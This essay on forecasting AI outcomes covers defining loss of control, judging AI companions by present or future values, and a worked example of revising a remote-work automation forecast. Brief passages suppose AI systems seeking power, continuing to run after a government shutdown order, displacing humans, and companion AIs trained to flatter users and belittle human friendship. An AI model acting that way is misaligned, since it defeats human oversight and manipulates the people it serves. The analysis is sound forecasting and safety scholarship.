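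The main objection to descriptive forecasts is that they omit what people care about most, and this is true of many existing questions. The tournament's definitions exclude any loss of control that leaves people alive. The wider survey would count Clara's catastrophe as a success if people rated their lives highly. The institute did ask separately when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Someone who shared both of the concerned group's median views would see a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 50% chance that AI displaces humans by 2045. If this person came to regard displacement itself as a catastrophe, the 20% would have to rise to at least 50%. Some participants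 did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

But if the list of events is too short, events can be added to it. Loss of control can be described without calling it bad. Forecasters could be asked whether, by 2060, any national government will have ordered the shutdown of an AI system that runs an essential service and found it still running a year later. To cover dependence on AI systems that still obey, they could also be asked whether any country still holds a yearly exercise in which people run its electricity grid without AI. Neither question captures everything Clara fears, because nobody can observe by 2060 that a condition is permanent. She would also need a bridge probability, such as the probability that no country will ever again run its grid without AI, given that none can in 2060.

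The list of outcomes is detailed enough when no reader would want to split any of them further. If some people would accept dependence on AI that voters had chosen, but not dependence that had grown without voters noticing, the two outcomes need separate probabilities. In practice, forecasters have to stop dividing outcomes at some point. Those who want to give an overall probability of catastrophe can state separately which outcomes they count as catastrophic.

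Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimates the chance that humanity loses power separately from the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. He gave a 65% chance that AI able to plan and act strategically would be feasible by 2070. Assuming each earlier step, he gave an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build it, a 40% chance that making it safe would be much harder than making it merely attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in ways that did over $1 trillion of damage. Together these give about 14%. He then gave a 40% chance that this would lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which brings the total to about 5%. A reader who accepts all his predictions but thinks disempowerment has only a 20% chance of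 being an existential catastrophe would get about 1%.

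## Predicting the values by which AI will be judged

Readers of Carlsmith's report can apply their own values to his probabilities today, but the people who live with powerful AI in 2040 may have different values. Suppose that by then many adults tell AI companions (chatbots they treat as friends or partners) things they tell nobody else. Many people today would consider that bad, while people who grew up with companions might see nothing wrong with it. A forecast that companions will do harm by 2040 is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster says whose values define harm.

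### Danaher's space of possible values

In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher proposed a systematic study of how values could change. It would cover both how people's values are likely to change (the descriptive question) and how they should (the normative question). Danaher noticed that people who worry about AI often expect enormous changes in technology but hardly any in values. Even someone sure that today's morality is correct has a reason to study the descriptive question, because she will want to protect that morality.

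For Danaher, an axiology consists of a list of goods and bads, the beings that matter morally, the ranking of these goods and beings, and the attitude people should take towards what they value, such as maximising or protecting it. All possible combinations make up the "axiological possibility space". A society moves through this space when it adds or drops a good, widens or narrows the circle of beings that matter, or changes the ranking. AI companions could cause any of these changes. People might stop thinking that a friend should need them in return, start to think AI companions matter morally, or rank dependable comfort above the company of other people.

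His first group of methods maps the logical options. For example, Christian List and Laura Valentini sorted theories of freedom into four conceptions, according to whether they object only to actual interference or also to possible interference, and whether they object to all interference or only to unjustified interference. One could do the same for friendship by asking whether a friend must have feelings and whether a friend must be free to leave. A companion with neither feelings nor the freedom to leave counts as a friend under only one of the four conceptions.

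The second group looks for causes of value change, using history, experiments and comparisons between cultures. Japan, where people generally accept robots more readily than in the West, could offer early evidence about companions. The third group organises collaboration between disciplines, because authors who work alone tend to focus on one technology and one favourite value.

Danaher illustrates the approach with a model based on the historian Ian Morris's theory that a society's source of energy shapes its values. In Morris's account, farming societies relied on heavy manual labour and inherited land, so they justified inequality and prized female chastity. Danaher replaces energy with intelligence and describes three types of society, which form the corners of a triangle. The first relies on individual intelligence and values freedom and self-reliance. The second relies on group intelligence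 and values cohesion and the common good. In the third, machines do the important thinking, and people value leisure, play and abundance. Real societies lie somewhere inside the triangle, and one that relied heavily on AI companions would presumably have moved towards the third corner.

Danaher calls the model overly simple and describes the project as scenario planning, so the model gives no probability that a society will be near any corner in 2040. Researchers also haven't shown that they can predict values. In a comment on *Predicting what future people value*, a forum introduction to the subject, a reader asked what the field had achieved. The post's author pointed to useful arguments by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom that competition might eliminate compassionate values, but did not claim any successful predictions.

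### Hopster's test of realism

Danaher realised that the space of possible values was far too large to search. It includes, for instance, valuing nothing but the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He hoped to narrow it using psychology, history and the goods philosophers already list, such as pleasure, friendship and health.

In *Future value change* (2022), Jeroen Hopster objects that this leaves "realistic" undefined and that the list of goods is too static. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the 20th century, and chastity lost much of its moral importance in the West after the 1960s. He proposes that a value change is a realistic possibility if it fits everything we know and has some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent.

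By this test, a realistic prediction is that people in 2040 will think it wrong for a company to delete an AI companion against its user's wishes. Users' attachment to their companions could cause this change in values, and the growth of moral concern for animals is a precedent. A society that considers all conversation between humans immoral is also possible, but no similar mechanism or precedent supports predicting it.

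The test makes the search manageable, but it does not show which realistic changes are likely. It can also exclude too much. Someone applying it in 1930 might well have found no support for sustainability as a major value. Hopster's partial answer is that new values often arise in response to problems societies face, so a forecaster should look at coming problems first. For companions, these might include the care of old people who live alone.

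When the aim is to guide decisions, Hopster recommends starting with the value changes that would do the most harm and then checking whether they are realistic. He draws a comparison with climate policy, where scientists rated a collapse of the Gulf Stream this century as highly unlikely, but he thinks it realistic and harmful enough to plan for. A company that makes AI companions might likewise prepare for the possibility that its users will come to see deleting one as something like killing.

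### How the ventilator changed the definition of death

Philosophers of technology have described several of the mechanisms that Hopster's test requires. Tsjalling Swierstra argues in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013) that people follow most moral rules out of habit. When a new technology disturbs a habit, people argue about it, and a new habit may emerge. The technology may reveal a consequence. X-rays and statistics showed what smoking does to people, and offering a guest a cigarette stopped being good manners. It may remove a penalty, as the contraceptive pill did by allowing women to have sex without risking pregnancy. It may also turn fate into choice, so that people must justify something they once accepted.

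The mechanical ventilator made it harder to say when a patient had died. Doctors had once treated a patient as dead when the heart and breathing stopped, and HCPLive's *How Jahi McMath's Case Exposed the Limits of Brain Death* (2026) describes how they checked for breath by holding a cloth to the mouth. In the mid-20th century, ventilators began to keep some patients breathing, with their hearts beating, after their brains had stopped working. Halsband (2025) explains in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* that these patients were dead by one criterion and alive by another, which left clinicians and relatives unsure how to treat them. The historian Robert Baker uses the term "moral disruption" for periods like this, when technology has undermined old norms without clearly leading to new ones. Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*,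 considers whether such disruption is harmful in itself, since people who lack settled norms cannot know their obligations.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating permanently unconscious patients with no sign of brain activity as dead. American states later wrote brain death into law alongside the older criterion. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) cites the change as a standard example and names both transplant medicine and the ventilator as causes. Surgeons needed organs that still had a blood supply, and under the new definition, taking them from a brain-dead patient whose heart was still beating did not count as killing. Historians disagree about how much this need influenced the definition.

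The argument continues. In BioEdge's *Are 'brain dead' patients really dead?* (2025), two bioethicists contend that brain-dead patients may still have the integrated functioning characteristic of human life. *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (Blog of the APA, 2026) says that newer techniques for restarting blood flow in a donor's body after the heart has stopped have also renewed the debate.

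If a forecaster in 1950 had been asked how many people surgeons would kill before 1990 by removing their hearts for transplant, the correct answer would have been thousands by the 1950 criterion for death and practically none by the 1990 criterion. She could have predicted every operation correctly and still given a number that readers in 1990 found absurd.

The case shows that a technology can change the standard by which people judge it, but not that AI companions will. Van de Poel argues that value change follows no general laws and that technology does not cause every change. He also distinguishes what people personally believe from what they think others believe. In Sudan and some other countries, female genital cutting is much more common than support for it, probably because people expect others to disapprove if they stop. AI companions could produce the reverse, with most users privately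 content but hiding their use because they expect disapproval. A forecaster of "acceptance" in 2040 needs to specify whether she means people's own approval or the approval they expect from others.

### Ghenis's experiment with language models

Surveys provide a long record of personal beliefs that forecasters can test their methods against. Max Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about moral and political issues since 1972. He gave language models the results for a question up to a certain year and asked them to predict the percentage of respondents who would give a particular answer in a later year.

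In one test, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, received data up to 2010 and forecast the 2024 results for 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. Ghenis also reports a 2.2-fold advantage on past data over simple trend methods, such as extending a straight line. The model usually got the direction right but underestimated large changes. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model forecast 46%. Ghenis counts 15 of the 16 directions as correct, although his table marks two as wrong, including one for an attitude that did not change.

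These results probably overstate the model's forecasting ability. Its training data ran until September 2021, so it may have included information about most of the period the model was supposed to predict. Ghenis acknowledges this and ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the interviews for the 2024 survey began. The main question was whether sexual relations between adults of the same sex are wrong. The share of Americans answering "not wrong at all" had risen from 13% in 1990 to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance that the result would lie between 66% and 72%, but the survey found 55%.

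The model was therefore off by 14 points, twice the error it would have made by repeating the 2021 figure. Continuing the rise from 2018 to 2021 in a straight line gives 67%, so GPT-4o did little more than extend the trend. It also overestimated support for legalising marijuana, though only by 4.5 points.

Acceptance of same-sex relations fell in every age group and among supporters of both parties, so younger generations replacing older ones cannot explain the change. Ghenis suggested a political backlash as the cause, but only after seeing the result. Support for abortion rights rose over the same three years, so a forecaster cannot assume that all liberal attitudes rise and fall together.

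This is limited evidence about forecasting values in general. The work is a preprint, Ghenis did not preregister his analysis, and the clean test covers two questions in one country over three years. The survey also moved from in-person interviews to a mix of methods in 2021, and then to mainly online questionnaires. People may admit disapproval more readily online, but the 2022 survey was already mainly online and found 61%, so most of the fall came after the switch. GPT-4o did not receive that 2022 figure, which would have shown that the rise had stopped.

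The failure still matters for forecasts of 2040, because the model was confident as well as wrong. Across the tests, the true answer fell inside the 90% ranges only about 40 to 50% of the time. Nobody yet knows whether the fall in acceptance will last. Ghenis thinks it may be temporary, and GPT-4o's later forecasts show acceptance recovering to 66% by 2030.

Ghenis would rather forecast what people would value under stated conditions, such as material abundance and time to deliberate. In the 2024 survey, 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest. He takes this as a hint of how abundance could change values, but admits that education or other factors may explain the gap. For AI companions, his approach would mean forecasting what people would think of them if everyone had enough money, human company and time to reflect. Surveys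 could test that forecast only if those conditions came about.

### One set of forecasts, three standards

Suppose a forecaster sees four ways AI companions could turn out by 2040, and has guessed how most people would judge each outcome if they were living in it.

| Outcome in 2040 | Probability | Acceptable by today's values? | Acceptable by the values she expects in 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people rely on companions | 40% | Yes | Yes |
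| Many rely on companions but keep their human friends; companies need a user's consent to delete one | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Many rely on companions but keep their human friends; companies delete them at will | 20% | Yes | No |
| Companions replace most close friendships | 25% | No | Yes |

She gives a 25% chance of an outcome that is bad by today's values and a 20% chance of one that is bad by the values she expects in 2040. If an outcome has to be acceptable by both standards, the chance of a bad one is 45%.

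### Judging by today's values

The best argument for using today's values is that people today decide what to build and need to justify it with reasons they can already recognise. These values are also easier to measure, since researchers can survey people this year about each outcome in the table. Once someone has written the values down, nobody can change them to suit the result, so a company cannot make its product look better under this standard by winning over its users in the 2030s.

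But earlier generations were often badly wrong. Swierstra describes how, before the contraceptive pill, people in the Netherlands guarded women's sexuality much more closely than men's and considered rape within marriage logically and legally impossible. Anyone who judged the 1980s by those values would have counted women's sexual independence as a harm. Today's unease about AI companions may reflect a similar prejudice, perhaps against people who find human company difficult.

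This objection shows that present values may be wrong, but not that later ones are better. Danaher points out that the rise of fascism narrowed the circle of people who were thought to matter. A change in values can be progress or regress, and a forecaster in 2026 can't tell which it is just from the fact that it comes later.

A forecaster can correct one kind of mistake without predicting future values. A host who offered cigarettes in 1950 already cared about her guests' health and lacked only the facts about smoking. Similarly, if trials in the 2030s show that AI companions relieve loneliness and leave people with just as many friends, this new evidence should change the verdict of many of today's critics, even if their values stay the same. A forecaster who uses today's values should therefore apply them to the best evidence available in 2040 rather than to today's guesses about the effects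 of companions.

More facts might not have corrected the view that slaves or women mattered less than free men. Some people criticized that view even when most held it, so a forecaster can look for similar dissent today. Besides a verdict based on the majority's values, she can publish one based on the values of the minority who already think that AI companions matter morally.

### Judging by the values of 2040

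One reason to judge AI by future values is that the people who live with the outcome will know what years with an AI companion are like. Van de Poel thinks it reasonable to assume that moral knowledge depends on relevant experience. It also seems presumptuous to call these people's lives bad if they have thought about the matter and disagree. Some forecasts have to consider future values, because whether a country bans AI companions in 2040 will depend on what its voters think then.

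However, AI may help to produce this approval. Suppose the forecaster is less sure about the fourth outcome than the table suggests, and gives a 50% chance that people living in it would disapprove of it. The outcome then contributes 12.5 percentage points (half of 25%) to her probability of a bad outcome. Now suppose that companies train AI companions to praise their users' way of life and belittle human friendship, and that this reduces the chance of disapproval to 10%. The contribution falls to 2.5 points, so her probability of a bad outcome falls by ten points even though people have no more friends than before.

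Swierstra argues that new technology often provokes a defence of the old norms and that nobody can know in advance which side will prevail. This contradicts the long-held belief of some technology enthusiasts that values always adapt in the end, as they did to trains and vaccination. The fall in the 2024 survey is another sign that acceptance can decline. If values did always adapt, almost any technology that lasted long enough would meet this standard, which would make the standard useless for judging technology.

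A value is not discredited because technology helped to cause it, since every generation's values have causes. The contraceptive pill helped to make sexual independence respectable, and few people now reject sexual independence for that reason. AI companions are a harder case because they can talk to their users every day on behalf of companies that profit when people approve of AI companionship. Transplant medicine also stood to benefit from the new definition of death, but it had no technology that could talk to people and persuade them to accept it.

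Future approval of AI companions should therefore count for more when it doesn't depend on the companions' influence. Researchers could compare heavy users with people who have never had a companion, and ask users whether they still approve after learning how the company trained their companion. If approval is common in both groups and users still approve after learning about the training, today's critics should take that approval seriously. If only heavy users approve, the companions may have caused that approval, and it would need to be judged along with their other effects.

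### Requiring both

An outcome that passes both standards is safer than one that passes only one. In the table, the deletion of companions fails the future standard, though people today may take it too lightly, and the loss of human friendship fails today's standard, though people in 2040 may no longer notice it. Ghenis similarly wants AI systems to prefer actions that remain acceptable across plausible future values.

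The drawback is that an outcome fails if it violates either standard, even when the other standard reflects moral progress. Applied in 1960, the rule would have counted changes that most people in the Netherlands now welcome as bad, because they violated the old sexual morality. Even doing nothing can fail. If people in 2040 regard leaving housebound people without companions as neglect, the first outcome in the table fails as well, and the probability of a bad outcome rises from 45% to 85%.

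The double test is therefore too strict as an overall verdict but useful for steps that are hard to reverse. A government that closes its visiting services for lonely people because AI companions seem cheaper may be unable to find the staff and volunteers again, so the closure should meet both standards first. When designers can keep a choice open, they don't have to rely on either standard. For example, a company could let users keep a copy of their companion until opinion about deletion settles. Hopster recommends this kind of adaptable design.

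When a forecaster publishes a single probability of harm, today's values are the best default for judging harm, provided that she writes them down with a date and applies them to later evidence. She should forecast future approval separately, as an event. For example, she could give the probability that a national survey in 2040 will find that most adults who have never used an AI companion would be content for a friend to have one as their closest confidant. Asking only about non-users gives less weight to people whose views a companion has shaped. But non-users may be few and unusual by 2040, so she should also state in advance how many the survey must include for the question to count.

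## Revising a forecast when its definition changes: a worked example

A forecaster's evidence, definitions and values can all change within a few months, and she then has to work out how each change should affect her forecasts. Irene, a fictional forecaster, advises the council of a city where many people do office jobs from home. In January she publishes a forecast giving a 70% chance that, by the end of 2030, a single AI system will pass a fixed set of professional tests in bookkeeping, customer support, scheduling and similar work.

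### From passing the tests to doing the job

In March the council tells Irene that it wants to know whether AI will be able to replace a typical remote worker by the same date, and that it has no interest in tests. She takes this to mean that AI could do the whole job of a remote worker of average skill for six months, at least as well as the worker and at no greater cost.

The 70% does not tell her how likely this new event is, so she estimates two bridge probabilities. If a system passes the tests by the end of 2030, she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will also be able to replace a typical remote worker by then. If no system passes, she puts the chance at 5%, because a system might do the job well and still fail one of the tests. Her forecast for the new event is

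0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 36.5%.

Her published number has almost halved, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

Research on real benchmarks supports a first bridge well below 100%. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) review three benchmarks of paid digital work. They expect higher scores to go with greater practical usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could automate digital professions from end to end. This is a good reason to treat the two events as separate, though Irene can't tell from it whether the bridge should be 50% or 30%.

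Forecasters may also need to estimate how the new event relates to what people ultimately care about. Toby Ord made this point under his essay *Broad Timelines*, when a reader complained that his milestones, such as AI being able to take over from humanity, were too vague to measure. Ord replied that he could forecast something checkable, such as AI being able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, but would then have to forecast how that date related to the deadline for making AI safe. People would also get stuck on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons. Irene avoids this problem by asking about a typical worker, but people may disagree about who is typical.

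### Faster progress behind a lower number

In June a new model passes several of the tests that Irene had expected to take longest. She thinks this result was twice as likely if some system will pass the full set by the end of 2030 as if none will. Her odds on the tests therefore double from 7:3 to 14:3, or about 82%. If she keeps the same bridges, her forecast for the job rises as well:

0.824 × 0.50 + 0.176 × 0.05 ≈ 42%.

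| | AI passes the tests by the end of 2030 | AI can replace a typical remote worker by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June result | 70% | 36.5% |
| After the June result | 82% | 42% |

Irene now expects faster progress than she did in January, and the June result raised her forecast for each event. But her headline forecast fell from 70% in January to 42% in June, so someone who compares the two headlines may conclude that she expects slower progress.

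It raised the forecast for the tests by 12.4 percentage points and the forecast for the job by 5.6. In her bridges, the chance that AI can do the job is 45 points higher if a system passes the tests than if none does, so each point added to the forecast for the tests adds 0.45 points to the forecast for the job.

### Dividing the fall between its causes

The council may ask how much the new definition contributed to the 27.9-point fall and how much the evidence offset it. Irene's answer will depend on which change she counts first.

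| Order | Effect of the definition | Effect of the evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition first, then evidence | −33.5 | +5.6 | −27.9 |
| Evidence first, then definition | −40.3 | +12.4 | −27.9 |
| Average of the two | −36.9 | +9.0 | −27.9 |

Irene can count the evidence before or after the change in definition. If she counts it first, she measures its effect on her forecast for the tests, and if she counts it last, she measures its effect on her forecast for the job. Both orders are valid even though she actually changed the definition before she saw the evidence, because both give 42%.

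Averaging each cause's contribution over all possible orders gives it a share that does not depend on which order we choose, and the shares still add up to the whole change. With three causes, there are six orders. Game theorists call this share the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation.

The same method works for real revisions. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved 24 months earlier. His lower time-horizon requirement accounted for six to nine of those months, so its average share is about seven and a half. A full account would treat the AI Futures Project's switch to METR's new task suite as a third cause.

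The 9.0-point average is a bookkeeping convention, not the effect of the news on any event that Irene forecast. Ideally, she should publish all four probabilities so that readers can make whichever comparison they want. If she has room for only one figure, she should give a council that cares about jobs the 5.6.

### When the bridge itself has to change

Irene could keep the same bridges in June only because she assumed that the test results told her nothing about the job beyond what they told her about the tests. Suppose instead that local firms try the new model and find that it passes the bookkeeping test but loses track of a client's instructions after a few days. Systems can evidently pass the tests without being able to do the work, so she lowers the first bridge from 50% to 30%. Her forecast for the job becomes

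0.824 × 0.30 + 0.176 × 0.05 ≈ 26%.

This is lower than her March forecast, even though the tests are now more likely to fall. Lowering the bridge to about 43% would have been enough to cancel out that increase. The wording of the new event hasn't changed, so she should record the lower bridge as a response to evidence, not as another change of definition.

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about AI for the year, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. In August, she reported in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI was reaching her milestones roughly 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Yet she did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for much larger milestones. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

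Her results support that caution. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, but she knew of none that had organised a wedding for 100 guests, which takes weeks of dealing with caterers, photographers and relatives. A remote worker's job is probably more like organising a wedding than solving Olympiad problems.

News can also raise a bridge. The Remote Labor Index, one of the benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed, is closer to Irene's new event than her own tests are. It has 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the benchmark.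 In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

If Irene had expected AI to stall on real projects, this rise would be a reason to increase the first bridge. With that bridge at 60%, her forecast for the job would be about 50%. Better software around the models may explain part of the rise, but that hardly matters for her question, because an employer could use the same software. The greater danger is counting the same progress twice. If one improvement in general ability explains both the freelance scores and the June test results, she already used some of that evidence when she doubled her odds on the tests.

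### The same probability, a different decision

The council is considering a $50 million fund to retrain and support remote workers. Suppose for simplicity that the fund would prevent all the harm residents would suffer if AI became able to replace those workers. The council values that harm at $100 million. At a probability of 42%, the expected harm is $42 million, less than the cost of the fund, so the council decides against it.

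After an election, the new council gives more weight to long-term unemployment and values the same harm at $150 million. Irene's probability is still 42%, but the expected harm rises to $63 million and the fund becomes worthwhile. The threshold for acting has fallen from 50% (50 / 100) to 33% (50 / 150). A councillor who now supports the fund has no reason to ask Irene for a higher forecast.

The change from $100 million to $150 million counts as a change of values only if the council still expects the same number of people to lose the same jobs. If the council has learned that twice as many residents work remotely as it thought, it has learned a fact about the size of the harm. Irene should record that fact separately, because someone with different values would need to consider it too.

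A change of definition can also reverse a decision. If the old council had treated the January forecast as a forecast of job losses, it would have calculated an expected harm of $70 million and paid for the fund. That would have been a mistake by the council's own values, because a system passing a test does not by itself cause job losses.

Once the harm is valued at $150 million, the decision depends more on how well the fund works than on Irene's forecast. The fund must prevent at least 79% of the harm (50 / 63) to be worth its cost. Even her March forecast of 36.5% would have justified a fund that worked perfectly.

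### Keeping the versions apart

For each forecast, Irene should record the date, the exact wording, the probability and the bridge to the previous version. She should also state any conditions, such as nobody slowing AI down, and whether she adjusted the probability toward other people's views. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, and explained that they usually keep such figures close to their own view so that forecasters don't defer to one another in a circle.

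The record should state which source will be used to judge the forecast. The Decoder gives Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index as 16.1%, but the Center for AI Safety's page gives 15.8%. A forecast that some system would reach 16% by that point would be true only according to The Decoder's figure.

The AI Futures Project comes closer to this practice than most forecasters, and its history of its own forecasts shows what happens when records are incomplete. The project found no numerical forecasts from Kokotajlo's first years of thinking about AGI, from 2013 to 2017. Where he or Lifland had given only a year, it assumed the middle of that year. It also entered a 2023 forecast by Kokotajlo, a median of 2027 for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, as a forecast of AGI. That may be close to what he believed, but the two events are different, and the history doesn't explain how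 to convert a forecast of one into a forecast of the other.

In April 2025, Lifland said he got his median for AGI by adding a year to his median for a superhuman coder, which was 2030. By January 2026, his medians for an Automated Coder and for AGI were about three years apart. Adding only one year to his new coding date would have put his AGI median in 2033 instead of 2035. Some of the wider gap may exist because the new coding milestone is easier to reach than the old one, but readers can ask about this only because he published both dates.

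When Irene changes the event, she should publish the old and new forecasts side by side for about a year so that readers can follow the trend across the change. She can then archive the old forecast, but she should keep it open until the end of 2030 and then score it on its original terms.

Suppose that by then a system has passed all the tests but AI still cannot replace a typical remote worker. Her June numbers give this outcome a 41% chance (0.824 × 0.50). The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Her January forecast for the tests scores (1 − 0.70)², or 0.09, and her June forecast for the job scores 0.42², or about 0.18. Anyone who scored the January forecast against the job would give it 0.70², or 0.49, and blame her for a claim she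 never made.

Cotra's review of her predictions includes a harder case. She had given about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August, AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people told her the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the papers. She judged that the prediction was ambiguous as worded and that AI had exceeded it in spirit, and reporting both verdicts is more useful than choosing the flattering one.

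She also changed one of her milestones and disclosed the change in a footnote. The original milestone was the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its human technical staff and slow down by no more than 25%. The new one, which she calls "parity", is the point at which the company would do better to fire those people than to give up its AI agents. She thinks the two come at about the same time. But if the staff without AI could work at only 40% of the company's full pace, AI alone would have to exceed 40% of that pace for parity and reach 75% for the original milestone. Parity could therefore come noticeably earlier, and an explicit conversion between the two milestones would make her assumption about their timing easier to check.

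### Several milestones instead of one

A forecaster who has already published probabilities for several events will have less to revise when people change their minds about which event matters. In January, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated during 2026, a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts, a 2.5% chance that AI could sustain itself without people, and a 0.5% chance of an irreversible loss of control. If AI cannot outperform top experts before it has automated AI research, the first two figures imply that, if AI research is almost fully automated during 2026, there is a 50% chance that AI will also outperform top experts that year.

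Sarma and colleagues offer a useful way to choose milestones by distinguishing between the first system with an ability, the ability's use in ordinary products and workplaces, and its measurable effects on society. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right. Irene could add a forecast of AI completing half the projects on the Remote Labor Index, and another of employers having handed a tenth of the city's remote jobs to AI. The first would probably resolve sooner than her main question, and the second is closer to what the council fears.

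Their review of April 2026 also lists gaps in AGI forecasting that records like Irene's would help to fill. They call for forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, standard formats for questions, and a "crosswalk" between formal definitions of AGI and the results that decision-makers can observe. A numerical crosswalk would be a set of bridge probabilities. But they also want independent researchers to test influential forecasts, which Irene cannot do for herself. The field most lacks a forecast of AGI that has resolved, and record-keeping cannot supply one.

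### Are bridges only guesses?

Irene has no data on how often systems that pass her tests can also do the job, so her 50% is a guess. But she would still be guessing if she left it out. Anyone who quotes the 82% as if it described remote workers assumes that the first bridge is 100% and the second is zero, which is a worse guess than hers.

She can also check how much the guess matters. If the first bridge could be anything from 30% to 70%, and the second anything from zero to 10%, her forecast for the job could be anywhere between 25% and 59%. She should publish this wide range, but almost all of it comes from the first bridge. Moving the second from zero to 10% changes the forecast by less than two points, because she now thinks a system will probably pass. Her time is therefore better spent finding out what happens when firms use systems that do well on the tests.

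The council doesn't need a precise estimate of the first bridge either. If the harm is valued at $150 million, the fund is worthwhile as long as that bridge is at least about 39%. If the harm is valued at $100 million, the bridge has to be at least about 60%. Agreeing that the bridge lies between 40% and 55% is therefore enough to show that the fund is worthwhile at $150 million but not at $100 million.

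Irene should also try to forecast the job directly, without relying on the tests, and use the bridge to check that her estimates are consistent. If her direct estimate is 55%, her 82% for the tests implies a first bridge of about 66%. She must then either defend that figure or change one of the others. The bridge also lets her use evidence about the tests, which will arrive more often than evidence about whole jobs.

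### Do the records repay their cost?

Writing down a date and a definition takes minutes, but maintaining two forecasts, explaining the difference and scoring each one years later takes much more work. Two numbers can also be more confusing than one, as when newspapers attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. This is a good reason to put the current forecast first, label the old one clearly and stop displaying it after a year.

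Sarma and colleagues argue that building unnecessary forecasting infrastructure would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting to build what is needed. They don't estimate the size of either mistake, and they warn elsewhere in their review that arguments of this form can justify almost any precaution. Their best evidence that scoring forecasts is worthwhile comes from an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Scoring therefore helps readers decide whom to trust, though it doesn't guarantee that forecasters learn from it.

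If the new council in Irene's city wrongly rejects the fund, the city loses $13 million on average ($63 million of expected harm less the $50 million cost). If the records cost $20,000 in staff time, they pay for themselves as long as they have at least a 1-in-650 chance of preventing that mistake. Someone who posts a forecast online, with no decision depending on it, has much less to gain from keeping records, so the date, the exact wording and a sentence about why the number changed are probably enough.
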